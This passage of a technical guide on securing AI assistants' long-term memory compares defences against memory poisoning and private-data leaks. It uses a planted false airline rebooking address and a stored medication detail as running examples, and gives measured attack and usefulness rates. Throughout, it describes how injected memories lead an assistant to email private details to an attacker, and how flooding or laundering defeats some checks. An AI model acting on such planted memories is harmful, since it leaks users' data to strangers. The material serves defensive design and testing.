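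A pre-filled link is harder to catch because the write matches what the user appears to have asked for. Automatic memories are another gap, because Microsoft describes the check only for explicit writes, and Copilot also draws inferences from chat history. An assistant that saved M3 under a general policy of noting useful contacts might never trigger the check.

If the check were extended to automatic writes, which the user rarely requests, a strict version would discard M1 if she had only mentioned aisle seats in passing. Microsoft has not published catch rates or false-alarm rates for Task Adherence, so a developer would have to measure both.

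### Scoring memories with AM-Sentry

Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry to defend against their own GhostWriter attack. It has three alternative policies for deciding what to save and an optional step that screens memories when they are recalled.

The loosest policy asks a language model only whether the information might be useful later. The middle policy has the model score four things from 0 to 1: how identifiable and trusted the origin is (*o*), how reliable the information is (*r*), what type it is (*t*) and how useful it is (*u*). Ordinary code then calculates:

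usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *t* × (1 − *o*)

The software saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. Suppose the model rates M3 as moderately useful and reliable (0.5 each). An untrusted email scores 0.2 for origin, and contact information scores 0.1 for type. Usefulness is then 0.5 and vulnerability is 0.08, so the software saves M3.

The formula can never reject a contact detail as dangerous, because a contact detail's vulnerability cannot exceed 0.1, whoever sent it. The formula would reject the same email if the email contained an instruction, because instructions have a type score of 1.0. This weakness is consistent with the test results, in which the middle policy still let at least 70% of the attacks into memory on every agent with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

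The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist that covers harm, sensitivity, source, contradictions, instructions, whether anyone can verify the claim and whether there is a reason to keep the entry. It rejects an entry if a model flags that it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, such as by redirecting messages, as M3 does. A second model then checks for signs that hostile text has manipulated the first.

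The optional screen at recall drops memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry on the false statements and polite requests that had been hardest to detect. The strictest policy reduced the share that entered memory to 15% on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 77% still got in. Adding the recall screen reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to under 12% with the three larger models and to 20% with Llama.

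The loss to the user seems modest. For one agent, the similarity between its answers and the correct ones generally fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the drop was larger with Llama because it also blocked legitimate memories. But this test covered a simulated five-day working week, which may contain few of the unusual but genuine messages that a strict policy would reject. For example, a genuine notice that an airline had moved its rebooking desk would look much like M3.

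The attackers in these tests did not know about AM-Sentry. An attacker who knew about it could word an email to satisfy the checklist. The researchers also chose the weights in their formulas by intuition.

Recall screens have a further weakness when the assistant has summarised the hostile text. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that the model wrote the summary itself, so without provenance a filter cannot distinguish it from a summary of harmless material. A developer who uses a recall screen therefore needs to keep the source of M3 attached through every rewrite.

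### Comparing where memories lead with A-MemGuard

A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for disagreement between memories. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it recalls several related memories, works out the reasoning each would lead to, and measures how far each one departs from the rest. It filters out memories whose reasoning departs from the consensus and stores the failure as a lesson for later decisions.

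This suits an agent that learns from past tasks. Suppose a hospital agent recalls five earlier requests about patient A. Four lead it to look up A's record, and one, planted by an attacker, leads it to look up patient B's. The planted request stands out even if its wording looks normal.

M3 doesn't fit this pattern. For a rebooking request, the assistant recalls a seat preference, a medication and an address, which supply different parts of the email rather than competing answers to one question. Torres and colleagues consider the method inapplicable to memories that store facts, because they provide no lines of reasoning to compare. *MemForm* (2026) faced a similar problem when it adapted A-MemGuard for its tests. With only one record there is no consensus, so the adapted version skips the comparison but doesn't treat the record as safe.

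An attacker can also create the consensus himself. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails against one that floods the store with consistent false ones. A stranger could try this by sending the same rebooking address in several notices. It also seems possible for A-MemGuard to reject a true entry, since the first true report of a change would disagree with all the older entries.

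The only available figures come from *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces the amount of work the system can handle by about 15%. These figures need caution because the survey attributes the method to different researchers and says the check happens before memory updates, whereas Lin and colleagues place it at recall. A developer shouldn't expect either figure to carry over to an assistant that stores facts.

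### Asking the user to confirm

The software can show the user a proposed memory and save it only if she agrees. This would expose many memories that would otherwise be saved without her knowledge, including promotional ones from a pre-filled link. Microsoft advises developers to confirm the user's intent, avoid creating memories automatically from untrusted sources and notify users of new memories.

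Asking the user "Save the airline's rebooking address?" would do little against M3, because she has no reason to doubt the address and may well want it saved. A better prompt would show that the address came from an email by someone she has never written to. Even then, she would have to check it elsewhere to know whether it was correct.

Another difficulty is that memory changes usually happen separately from the user's conversation, as Microsoft notes, so nobody may be present to approve them. The software could hold new entries until the user returns, but the user might then approve a long list without reading it. Microsoft's guidance includes no measurements of how often users catch a bad memory or how quickly they tire of being asked.

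The scope of an approval also matters. In PerMIT, a system described by Lin and colleagues, each confirmation covers one exact value and one tool. Under a rule like this, agreeing to save the rebooking address would not also authorise an email to it. The user would be interrupted again when the assistant was about to send M2, which would give her a second chance to stop the attack. This second prompt also protects against leaks with no attacker, provided it shows her the medication as well as the recipient.

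### Separating stores and checking ownership

If the example assistant serves a whole office, the first protection for M2 is to keep each person's memories in a separate store. Where people need to share a store, the software can label each entry with the people allowed to see it and filter entries by that label before recall. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that a search by meaning doesn't enforce access rules by itself.

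*Authorization Before Context* (2026) filters memories before the model reads anything. Ordinary code checks whether the person asking belongs to a memory's audience, and removes the memory if not. M2 would never enter the context window when the colleague asks about team travel, so no question could get the model to reveal it. The paper reports no leaks, but this result follows from the design and does not measure resistance to attack. The paper leaves forged and outdated labels for later tests.

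Separating users' memories can reduce unauthorized access without preventing inappropriate disclosures. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve several users, measured how often information was visible to someone without the right to see it and how often it was disclosed where it was inappropriate. The first rate was 10.1% with private stores alone and 36.5% when the system also had a shared store. The second rate was 13.7% with private stores, only slightly below the 16.1% for assistants with no memory.

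The landlord letter, for example, passes every ownership check because the user's assistant recalls M2 from her own store for her own task.

Users lose some benefits of shared knowledge when their stores are separate. In the same benchmark, combining private and shared memory increased the completeness of results from 58.9% without memory to 65.5% and halved the number of messages the agents exchanged. An office could keep a shared store for information such as the company's travel policy and bar personal details from it.

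A filter can also check text after the assistant recalls it. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested one that removes sensitive details from text passing between the parts of a multi-agent system. The filter reduced leakage in those internal channels from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the agents' task success rate fell by 4.7 percentage points. In the example assistant, a similar filter could remove M2 before the model drafts the letter to the landlord.

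Checking memories one at a time would still miss private facts that can be inferred only from several memories together. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, two memory systems disclosed such facts at rates of 13.9% and 11.1%, compared with 22.9% when the model had the full history. The rates were lower partly because the systems didn't retrieve some of the relevant records. Retrieving fewer records can therefore reduce the risk, but a developer can't assume that the records left out will be the ones that would reveal a private fact.

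### Rules that follow a memory from storage to reply

Ownership determines who may use M2, but solving the landlord problem requires rules about who may be told the information. *EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies such rules when it stores a memory, recalls one or writes a reply.

The user sorts her contacts into levels of trust, which she can divide into areas such as work and private life. She also assigns categories of information to those levels. When the software stores M2, a language model puts it in a category, which determines who can normally receive it. The software can also record exceptions, such as a whitelist that lets her pharmacist receive M2 or a blacklist that excludes one relative. If the two lists conflict, the blacklist takes precedence.

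At recall, the software checks these labels against the person who will read the reply. Combined facts may be shared only with people allowed to see every one of them. The system then removes or blurs forbidden details before the model writes its answer. Without this last step, 49.3% of replies contained at least one fact that the recipient should not have received, compared with 18.0% with it. A simpler system that relied on instructions in the prompt leaked in 73.8% of replies.

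Sun and colleagues tested 30 questions with different recipients, drawn from ten fictional life stories. They supplied the relevant conversations directly because existing memory systems could not reliably find them. The 18.0% therefore measures how well the rules control a reply when the relevant conversations are supplied, not how a complete assistant would perform. The people in the stories also had clear relationships with the user, whereas a real contact may be both a colleague and a friend.

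Results were less encouraging in a small test on two CIMemories profiles, where EP-Mem leaked 46.5% of the improper details at least once and included 59.2% of the necessary ones. Filtering the memories without the rest of the system reduced the leaks to 31.8% but kept only 35.7% of the necessary details. A stricter rule for M2 could therefore leave out the medication when the user wants the airline to know about it.

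The user's main work is setting up the rules and keeping them current. She may have to change them after a divorce or a new job. The model can also put a memory in the wrong category. In the tests, it assigned the correct privacy level to 94 of 100 events.

These rules also depend on identifying the recipient correctly. Suppose the user allows the assistant to send M2 to her airline for a rebooking. The assistant looks up the airline's address and finds the stranger's address in M3. If the software accepts it as the airline's, the disclosure rule allows the email to the stranger. The developer has to protect the contact details that the rules rely on as well as the private facts they cover.

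### Replacing private details on the user's device

A provider doesn't always need to see the details its memory system stores. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model on the user's device to find private details before a message goes to the cloud. The device saves each detail in a local database and replaces it in the message with a placeholder that shows its type. When the cloud's reply arrives, the device puts the original details back.

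The software might turn "takes blood-pressure medication" into "takes [medication 1]". The cloud service can still remember that the user takes a medication and connect that fact with later conversations. A thief who copied the cloud store, or a court that obtained the provider's records, would see the placeholder instead of the type of medication. They would still learn that the user takes medication, which may be enough to confirm a suspicion an employer already has.

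MemPrivacy sorts information into four levels by how easily it identifies someone and how much harm its exposure could cause. Ordinary preferences are in the lowest level and stay readable, so M1 would remain in the cloud as plain text. Medical information is in the third level, and passwords are in the fourth. Users can choose which of the upper levels the device hides.

Any private detail the device misses goes to the cloud unchanged. The largest MemPrivacy model scored 86.0% on one set of conversations and 94.5% on another with fewer private details. These scores depend on both finding the right words and assigning them the right level and type, so they don't measure the share of private details the model caught. The paper reports that placeholders reduced the usefulness of three memory systems by no more than 1.6%. On the first set, the model took about two seconds per input on a data-centre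 processor. An ordinary phone could be slower.

Placeholders protect M2 from the provider more than from other recipients. If the cloud service sent the emails itself, the landlord would get only a meaningless placeholder, but so would the real airline when it needed the details. If the device restores the details before sending, any recipient can read them, whether that is the landlord, the airline or the stranger behind M3.

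The system does not check whether a memory is true. If it also processed incoming mail, it would probably treat the false rebooking address as a private contact detail, hide it from the cloud, and restore it unchanged when the user needed it.

### Keeping less for less time

Information that the software never saves cannot leak from the memory store. Microsoft recommends keeping credentials, payment data and government identity numbers out of memory. It would allow an assistant to save health information only if the user states it explicitly. Under that rule, the software could save M2, which the user said, but could not save "has a heart condition" as an inference from it.

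Collecting less also makes the assistant less helpful. When Kaneko and colleagues added filtering to their simulated conversations, both leakage and the quality of replies fell. Replies were still better than those from an assistant without memory when the filter was mild, but only about as good when it was strict, partly because the assistant had less earlier information to carry forward. Omitting M2 may suit a user who rarely discusses her health but annoy one who often asks for help with meals.

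Shorter retention is a compromise. The software could delete M2 after the trip the user mentioned it for, though she would have to repeat it next time. Time limits can also help against hostile content. If unused memories expire after 30 days, a dormant instruction planted in January will be gone before a tax question can trigger it in March. But M3 could still do damage within the 30 days, and it could last longer if the limit restarts whenever the assistant recalls it.

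Deleting the main entry may not be enough. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) recovered 18.3% of deleted facts from related text that the system had kept. An expiry rule therefore needs to cover summaries and past chats as well as the memory list the user sees.

### Why one control rarely covers both directions

Encryption turns stored memories into text that nobody can read without a key. It protects M2 if a thief copies the database or a backup but not the key. It doesn't protect M2 from the assistant, because the model needs readable text.

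The software encrypts the false address in M3 before storing it, just as it does with M1. When the user asks about a cancelled flight, the software finds M3, decrypts it and puts it into the context window exactly as the assistant saved it. Even a seal that detects later changes would show that M3 is intact, because the address was already false when the assistant wrote it.

Injection screening has the opposite gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email her real airline about an aisle seat, and the assistant adds that she takes blood-pressure medication (M2). M2 is true and came from the user, and she chose the recipient. Injection screening would not catch the mistake because there is no hostile instruction to detect. The assistant should not have included M2, so the developer needs a control that compares the information with the recipient and the purpose.

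Some controls help in both directions. AM-Sentry's recall screen drops irrelevant memories, which could keep M2 out of the landlord letter, although Torres and colleagues did not test it for that purpose. A confirmation before sending can catch both an unnecessary detail and an unfamiliar address. The table compares the controls for the example assistant, with the effects on M2 and M3 inferred from how each control works.

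| Control | M2 leaking out | M3 entering or returning | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection screening | Can stop a stored command that would send M2; misses details the assistant volunteers | Catches many commands but misses plain false facts | Loses harmless notes that resemble attacks |
| Penalty for untrusted sources | Helps only by keeping M3 out of recall | A weak penalty fails; a strong one excludes true notices too | May lose access to real flight details |
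| Matching the write to the request | Helps only by blocking hostile writes | Catches explicit writes she didn't request; can miss pre-filled links | May lose useful memories if it also covers automatic writes |
| AM-Sentry, strictest policy with recall screen | May drop M2 when it is irrelevant | Blocks most attacks in tests by attackers unaware of it | Slightly worse answers; may reject genuine changes |
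| A-MemGuard | No direct effect | Little help, because M3 has no competing memories | Slower replies |
| User confirmation | Works if she sees the recipient and the details before sending | Exposes silent writes; a plausible address may pass | Repeated interruptions |
| Separate stores and ownership filters | Stop colleagues from recalling M2; allow the landlord letter | Keep out colleagues' entries but not a stranger's email to her | Less shared knowledge |
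| Filter on recalled text | Can remove M2 before the model writes | No effect unless it also checks sources | May remove details the task needs |
| Disclosure rules | Limit M2 to permitted recipients | No direct effect; M3 can make a stranger look permitted | Rules to set up and maintain |
| Placeholders | Hide M2 from the provider or a thief, but not from a recipient once restored | No effect | Processing on her device |
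| Less data, shorter retention | Less to leak | Can remove M3 before she needs the address | Has to repeat herself |
| Encryption | Stops a thief without the key | No effect on recall | Usually unnoticeable |

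## Writing rules that join a memory's source to the data's destination

The false rebooking desk can get past both an injection screen and a disclosure rule, because neither checks where the recipient's address came from. Information-flow control closes this gap by labeling data with its source and permitted readers, and using ordinary code to block any action that breaks the rules.

### The two-label rule

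Each memory carries a trust label, which records whether it came from a trusted source, and a reader label, which lists who may receive it. The software uses them in four steps:

1. At the memory write, it sets the trust label from the channel the content arrived through, never from the wording. M1 and M2 are trusted because the user typed them. M3 is untrusted because it came from a stranger's email.
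2. When the model makes something new from stored memories, the software passes the labels on. The result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result.
3. At recall, the labels return with the memory, however many sessions have passed.
4. Before the assistant sends anything, code outside the model checks the labels and blocks the send if they don't permit it.

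The check has to run outside the model because hostile text could persuade the model to ignore a rule in its prompt.

Write *T*(*x*) for the trust label of *x* and *R*(*x*) for the set of people who may read it. If *d* is made from memories *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, then:

*T*(*d*) = trusted if *T*(*m*₁), …, *T*(*m*ₙ) are all trusted, and untrusted otherwise

*R*(*d*) = *R*(*m*₁) ∩ *R*(*m*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*m*ₙ)

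The code allows a send only if all three of these conditions hold:

*T*(decision to send) = trusted

*T*(choice of recipients) = trusted

recipients ⊆ *R*(message)

Suppose anyone who handles the user's travel may read M1. Her doctor and pharmacist may read M2, and so may an airline when she asks the assistant to tell it. The rule then gives these results:

| Proposed email | Decision to send | Choice of recipient | May the recipient read it all? | Result |
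|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 to the address in M3 | Trusted: the user asked | Untrusted: it came from M3 | The airline may, but this is a stranger | Blocked |
| M1 and M2 to an airline address she typed | Trusted | Trusted | Yes | Allowed |
| A letter about her lease, including M2, to her landlord | Trusted | Trusted | No | Blocked until the assistant removes M2 |
| Her health question to a stranger, because of a dormant instruction | Untrusted | Untrusted | No | Blocked |

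The rule blocks the first email even if no one has worked out that M3 is false. It would also block an email to a real airline desk whose address the assistant had learned the same way. The rule covers only what the assistant sends. The user could still write to the false desk herself, so the screen has to show her where the address came from.

### Why labels spread too far

A language model mixes everything in its context window, and code outside the model can't trace which memory led to which word. It is safest to assume that every output depends on everything the model has read, so once the assistant recalls M3, all its later decisions in that conversation count as untrusted.

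The reader labels spread in the same way. An explicit list of saved facts puts M2 in every conversation, so under the safe assumption the landlord isn't allowed to read anything the assistant writes, even an email about the lease that never mentions her medication. To avoid this, a developer can keep M2 out of the context window when the task doesn't need it, or track individual pieces of data instead of whole conversations.

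### What FIDES and CaMeL do

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, comes close to the two-label rule. It labels data for both trust and confidentiality. Its trusted-action policy permits a tool call only if trusted data led to it, and its permitted-flow policy requires that the recipients be allowed to read the data. The two-label rule requires both conditions for every send.

FIDES limits the spread of labels by hiding some tool results from the model that plans the work. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *PerMIT* that a separate, quarantined model can inspect the hidden text but must answer in a fixed format. For example, it might answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an email announces a cancelled flight. A hostile email could cause a wrong answer but not supply a new address.

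CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in the same year, also keeps untrusted content away from the planning model. For a rebooking request, the plan might be to find the airline's address, write the email and send it. Each piece of data carries tags, called capabilities, that a policy checks before a tool runs, and the system can ask the user to confirm. Which actions are blocked depends on each tool's policy. A policy that accepted any recipient the user had named would stop the email to M3's address but allow the landlord letter containing M2.

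Planning without reading the data is difficult when the next step depends on the data's contents. Jiang and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in automated tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works.

Both systems were designed for a single session. According to *MemLineage*, FIDES does not keep its labels when the model turns what it has read into a new memory. In the first session, FIDES would label the rebooking address as coming from a stranger. If the assistant saved the address without that label, M3 would appear trustworthy in the next session.

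Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a defence of this kind that assumed its memory was clean. It did no better than no defence, with direct attacks succeeding 84% of the time and disguised ones 68%. But Louck built this defence to represent the whole class. The results show the effect of that assumption, not how FIDES or CaMeL would perform if a developer stored their labels with each memory.

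### Four defences against Trojan Hippo

Piet and colleagues tested four defences for the memory system of their simulated email assistant. For each defence, they searched for new attack emails to adapt the attack to it.

**Storing only user messages** means discarding the assistant's replies and tool output before writing to memory. This would keep M3 out unless the user repeated the address or a pre-filled link put it in her message box. The researchers did not test this rule with the explicit list because the assistant decides what to save there, and an attack can influence that decision.

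**Refusing writes after untrusted reading.** Once the assistant reads or searches the inbox, it can't save anything for the rest of the session.

**Shortening entries.** The software limits each entry to 80 characters. This can separate a hostile instruction from the subject that triggers it, but M3 is short enough to fit.

**Blocking sends from tainted sessions.** A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or recalls a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends. Anything the assistant saves during a tainted session is also tainted, and the software blocks every attempt to send email from that session.

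Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 15% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and memory design. For each defence, the table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of 20 test cases in which the assistant emailed the user's private details to the attacker after 100 harmless sessions. The first figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second for GPT-5-mini.

| Defence | Explicit list | Extracted facts | Searchable archive | Rolling history |
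|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store only user messages | Not tested | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| Refuse writes after untrusted reading | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Shorten entries | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | Not tested |
| Block sends from tainted sessions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Shortening entries was the weakest defence. With Gemini and the explicit list, the attack worked as often as it did with no defence, because an attacker who knows the limit can write a shorter instruction. The other three defences had results too close to rank with confidence on so few cases.

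Piet and colleagues also measured how well the assistant did seven kinds of ordinary task with no attack under way. If *u*₁ to *u*₇ are the success rates, the two averages are:

arithmetic mean = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₇) / 7

harmonic mean = 7 / (1/*u*₁ + 1/*u*₂ + … + 1/*u*₇)

The harmonic mean falls sharply when one task has a low success rate, and it counts as zero if any task never succeeds. The table gives the arithmetic mean and then the harmonic mean for Gemini.

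| Defence | Explicit list | Extracted facts | Searchable archive | Rolling history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 72% | 94% / 93% | 99% / 99% | 86% / 0% |
| Store only user messages | Not tested | 76% / 50% | 89% / 70% | 75% / 0% |
| Refuse writes after untrusted reading | 54% / 0% | 66% / 0% | 71% / 0% | 57% / 0% |
| Shorten entries | 59% / 48% | 79% / 64% | 89% / 88% | Not tested |
| Block sends from tainted sessions | 51% / 0% | 65% / 0% | 71% / 0% | 57% / 0% |

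With the archive, blocking sends left an arithmetic mean of 71% but a harmonic mean of zero, which shows that at least one kind of task had become impossible. The rolling history is an exception because its harmonic mean was already zero without a defence. Gemini could not recall older facts once later text had pushed them out of the window.

GPT-5-mini lost usefulness in much the same way, but storing only user messages hurt it more. With the archive, its harmonic mean fell from 99% to zero because it could no longer recall any of its own earlier suggestions.

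The table gives Gemini's scores with the archive on individual tasks, to show how much each defence lowers performance. It leaves out two kinds of task, recalling what the user had said recently and recalling what they had said long ago, because Gemini scored 100% on both under every defence.

| Task | No defence | Store only user messages | Refuse writes | Shorten entries | Block sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
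| Recall the assistant's own earlier suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session in which it read the inbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Answer an email with text the user supplies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer an email using a fact from a session in which it read the inbox | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Answer an email using facts from other earlier sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

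Refusing writes and blocking sends have the same two averages, but they suit different assistants. Refusing writes lets the assistant answer mail, but it forgets anything it learned in a session where it read the inbox. Blocking sends lets it remember those things, but it can't answer an email it has just read.

### What the 0% result covers

Piet and colleagues prove that blocking sends from tainted sessions stops their attack. The assistant saved the attacker's instruction after reading the inbox, so the memory is tainted. To carry out the instruction, the assistant has to recall that memory, which taints the new session, and the software then blocks the send. The proof holds however the model behaves, but it assumes that the software recognises every untrusted source, keeps the taint label on every memory and controls every way of sending data out.

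The released code did not fully meet these assumptions. Jiang and colleagues ran it with other models, and the attack succeeded in two of 20 cases with GLM-5 on both the explicit list and extracted facts. They found that searching the inbox marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that allows or blocks sends. The logs don't show whether a poisoned memory caused these sends. The policy could still be sound, but a developer who copied this code would not get the protection the policy is meant to provide.

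Piet and colleagues expected the policy to block answers that combine an email with facts from earlier sessions, yet in their original results Gemini scored 100% on that task with the archive. The same fault may have let those emails through, or the test may not have made the assistant read the inbox before sending.

The policy's larger limit is that it tracks only where data came from. Suppose the user opens a new conversation and asks for a letter to her landlord, whose address she typed herself. The assistant recalls M2, which she also typed, and never opens the inbox. The session is untainted, so the policy lets the assistant send the landlord a letter that mentions her medication. The 0% attack success rate doesn't include this leak. Preventing it requires the reader label, which this policy lacks.

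### MemLineage: tracing what a memory came from

Three newer systems are designed to keep the protection without blocking every attempt to send data. MemLineage does this by recording which earlier memories each new memory came from.

Every entry has a digital signature that identifies who wrote it, and a log that makes later changes detectable. The assistant's genuine signature on M3 would not reveal the stranger behind it, so the software also records which entries were in front of the model when it wrote a new one, and how strongly each influenced the result. It gives each link a weight *w* from 0 to 1 and each memory a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A new memory takes the highest risk level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold *τ*:

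risk(new memory) = max risk(*p*), over all parents *p* with *w*(*p*) > *τ*

Before a sensitive action, the software checks the memories that influenced it. It can then refuse the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and try again, or replace a suspect value with one from a trusted source. For the example assistant, it could replace M3's address with one the user had typed earlier. The untrusted memory stays available for harmless uses, such as answering a question about the notice.

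*MemLineage* proves that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites if every link in the chain stays above the threshold, but that is hard to guarantee. In one of its simulations, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it. With a threshold of 0.3, the chain breaks at the fifth rewrite, where the weight drops to about 0.22 from about 0.31 at the fourth. If no parent is above the threshold, the system treats the new memory as trusted by default.

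A developer can avoid this by giving every memory in the context window a weight of 1. But then harmless notes also inherit M3's label if the assistant recalled M3 while writing them, and the spreading problem returns.

In the main tests, the system blocked every attack of the three types tried, while signatures alone stopped only one type. The tests used scripted agents and attacks, so they show that the rules work as designed but don't measure how well a real model identifies a memory's parents. The system also does not try to protect confidentiality.

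### TMA-NM: authority from an authenticated origin

Louck argues that defences fail when an attacker can change the evidence they rely on. He describes three ways to make an untrusted claim look trustworthy, which he calls laundering. The assistant may rewrite the claim in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant it several times so that it seems confirmed.

His system, TMA-NM, bases a memory's authority on the channel it arrived through and records this outside the memory. What the user typed, or what an approved tool returned from trusted inputs, can authorise an action. Untrusted content can't authorise an action, and neither can anything derived from it, including an approved tool's output if the assistant gave the tool untrusted input.

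To decide on a send, the software looks at the value that matters most for security, such as the recipient's address:

1. If no untrusted memory suggested the address, it allows the send.
2. If one did, it allows the send only if at least two independent trusted sources support the address.
3. Otherwise, it needs a new approval from the user for this exact action, which it can use only once.
4. Without that approval, it refuses.

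M3 would fail at step 2 even if the stranger sent the notice five times, because repeated claims from untrusted sources don't count. A real desk's address could pass if, for example, the airline's authenticated booking service and a separate company directory both listed it. That second route keeps the system useful. When Louck removed it, the attacks still failed, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

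In the main experiment with eight models, no attack led to a harmful action. TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support and required the user to confirm the other legitimate actions. Louck also ran TMA-NM with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of those episodes without TMA-NM and in none with it, because Mem0 could change the text but not the separate record of its origin.

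Louck's version of a lineage defence, based on the design of *MemLineage*, let 47% of laundered attacks through. It relied on links inferred by a model, and it trusted a memory by default when it found no clear link. A stricter default stopped attacks that relied on the assistant's own summaries but also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

The proof assumes that the software labels each channel correctly and that an attacker can't compromise two independent trusted sources or the channel the user approves actions through. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation. Louck extends the result to more memories and sessions with a further check and a handwritten argument, so the general case isn't fully machine-checked. The guarantee covers only consequential actions, so the assistant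 may still repeat M3 to the user if it shows where the claim came from.

### PerMIT: confirming the exact value

PerMIT divides the work between two models. The protected model talks to the user, plans and calls tools, but it sees an untrusted memory only as a reference number. A second model can read the memory store but has no tools. To get the content behind a reference or use it in a sensitive action, the protected model has to go through a confirmation gate. The gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

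For a rebooking, the gate would show the address in M3, the stranger's email that the address came from, and her request to write to the airline. She or a language model could then approve or reject the action.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. First, every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value she approved, character for character, for that tool. The second property covers influence that a list of approved values would not reveal. Untrusted memories can affect the protected model's behaviour only through what the gate displays and the decisions made there. If two runs have the same starting state, user messages and random choices but different untrusted memories, the model behaves identically as long as the gate's displays and the decisions made there are also the same.

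The proof checker Lean verified both properties for a single user and interactions of any length. The proofs assume that the software labels sources correctly, stored text never changes, and the gate displays values accurately. They also treat every approved value as trusted. If the user approves M3's address because the notice looks genuine, the stranger receives the email even though the system has kept its guarantee.

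An approval also lasts longer than she might expect, because it isn't limited to one occasion or purpose. If she approves the false address for email once, she might not be asked again the next time the assistant writes to it. Under TMA-NM, each approval works only once, so she would have to approve the address again, which is safer but more tiresome.

The tests used the Trojan Hippo cases with four main models. When each model checked its own requests at the gate, no attack succeeded and the harmonic mean of usefulness was between 79% and 90%, compared with zero when sends from tainted sessions were blocked. But the models also rejected 9% to 14% of the requests they checked during harmless tasks. With Kimi-K2.5, using a small separate model as the checker instead of a gate that always decided correctly cut the harmonic mean from 90% to 50%.

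The zero attack success rate is weaker evidence for the checkers than it looks, because attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time even when the gate approved everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the attacks without any defence. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who adapt their wording to a particular checker.

They also propose letting users share approvals so that each person sees fewer prompts. In a simulation of 120 users, sharing reduced the approvals required of each person by an average of 2.36, or 38%. In the office version of the assistant, sharing would also let several colleagues who trusted the same false notice approve M3 for everyone else.

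None of the three systems would stop the landlord letter, because M2 and the landlord's address both came from the user. A developer who adopts one of these systems still has to add the reader label.

### Choosing by the tasks the assistant must do

The best defence depends on what people use the assistant for. Piet and colleagues suggest weighting each task by how much it matters in a particular product:

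weighted usefulness = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*₇*u*₇, where the weights add up to 1

They define three sets of weights, for an assistant that mainly recalls information, one that handles a lot of email and one in between. These are plausible scenarios, not measurements of what users do. Applying them to Gemini's scores with the archive gives the following:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Mainly recall | Balanced | Mainly email |
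|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store only user messages | 5% | 87% | 94% | 90% |
| Refuse writes after untrusted reading | 5% | 91% | 82% | 72% |
| Shorten entries | 30% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Block sends from tainted sessions | 0% | 90% | 84% | 72% |

Piet and colleagues favour refusing writes for the recall-focused assistant and storing only user messages for the other two. But for the recall-focused assistant, blocking sends is almost as useful and comes with a proof. An assistant that only answers questions about mail would lose nothing if sends were blocked.

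A weighted average, like the arithmetic mean, can hide the fact that a defence makes a task impossible. The email-focused assistant scores 72% with sends blocked, even though it can't answer an email it has just read. So before calculating any average, a developer should list the product's essential tasks and rule out any defence that makes one of them impossible.

The example assistant has to read mail, answer it and help when a flight is cancelled, so its developer can't block every send after it reads the inbox. Refusing all memory writes after that point would lose what the user said while they were going through her mail. Storing only her messages would leave out the flight details in the airline's confirmation email, but the assistant could search the mailbox for them when she asks. If the developer needs it to remember facts from email, it can store them with an untrusted label and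 use them in answers, as long as it can't use them to choose a recipient.

For sending email, checking the recipient would be less disruptive than a ban. The assistant could write freely to addresses the user has typed and ask her to confirm any address that came from elsewhere. The reader label would then determine whether M2 may go in the email. She would have an extra step when an airline really had moved its rebooking desk to a new address. The confirmation prompt should advise her to check the new address on the airline's website.

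## Testing the threat model across sessions

The developer has to test the assistant over a series of sessions, because the false airline notice arrives in one conversation and the email to the stranger is sent in another, perhaps weeks later. A tester who stopped after the first conversation would see an accurate summary of the user's mail and nothing wrong. The developer also has to record what happens at each point where the attack could fail.

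### A test protocol

Suppose the developer has added the recipient check and the reader labels to the example assistant. A test could go like this:

1. Hold several weeks of ordinary conversations with a test user, so that the assistant has M1, M2 and plenty of unremarkable memories. Save a copy of every store.
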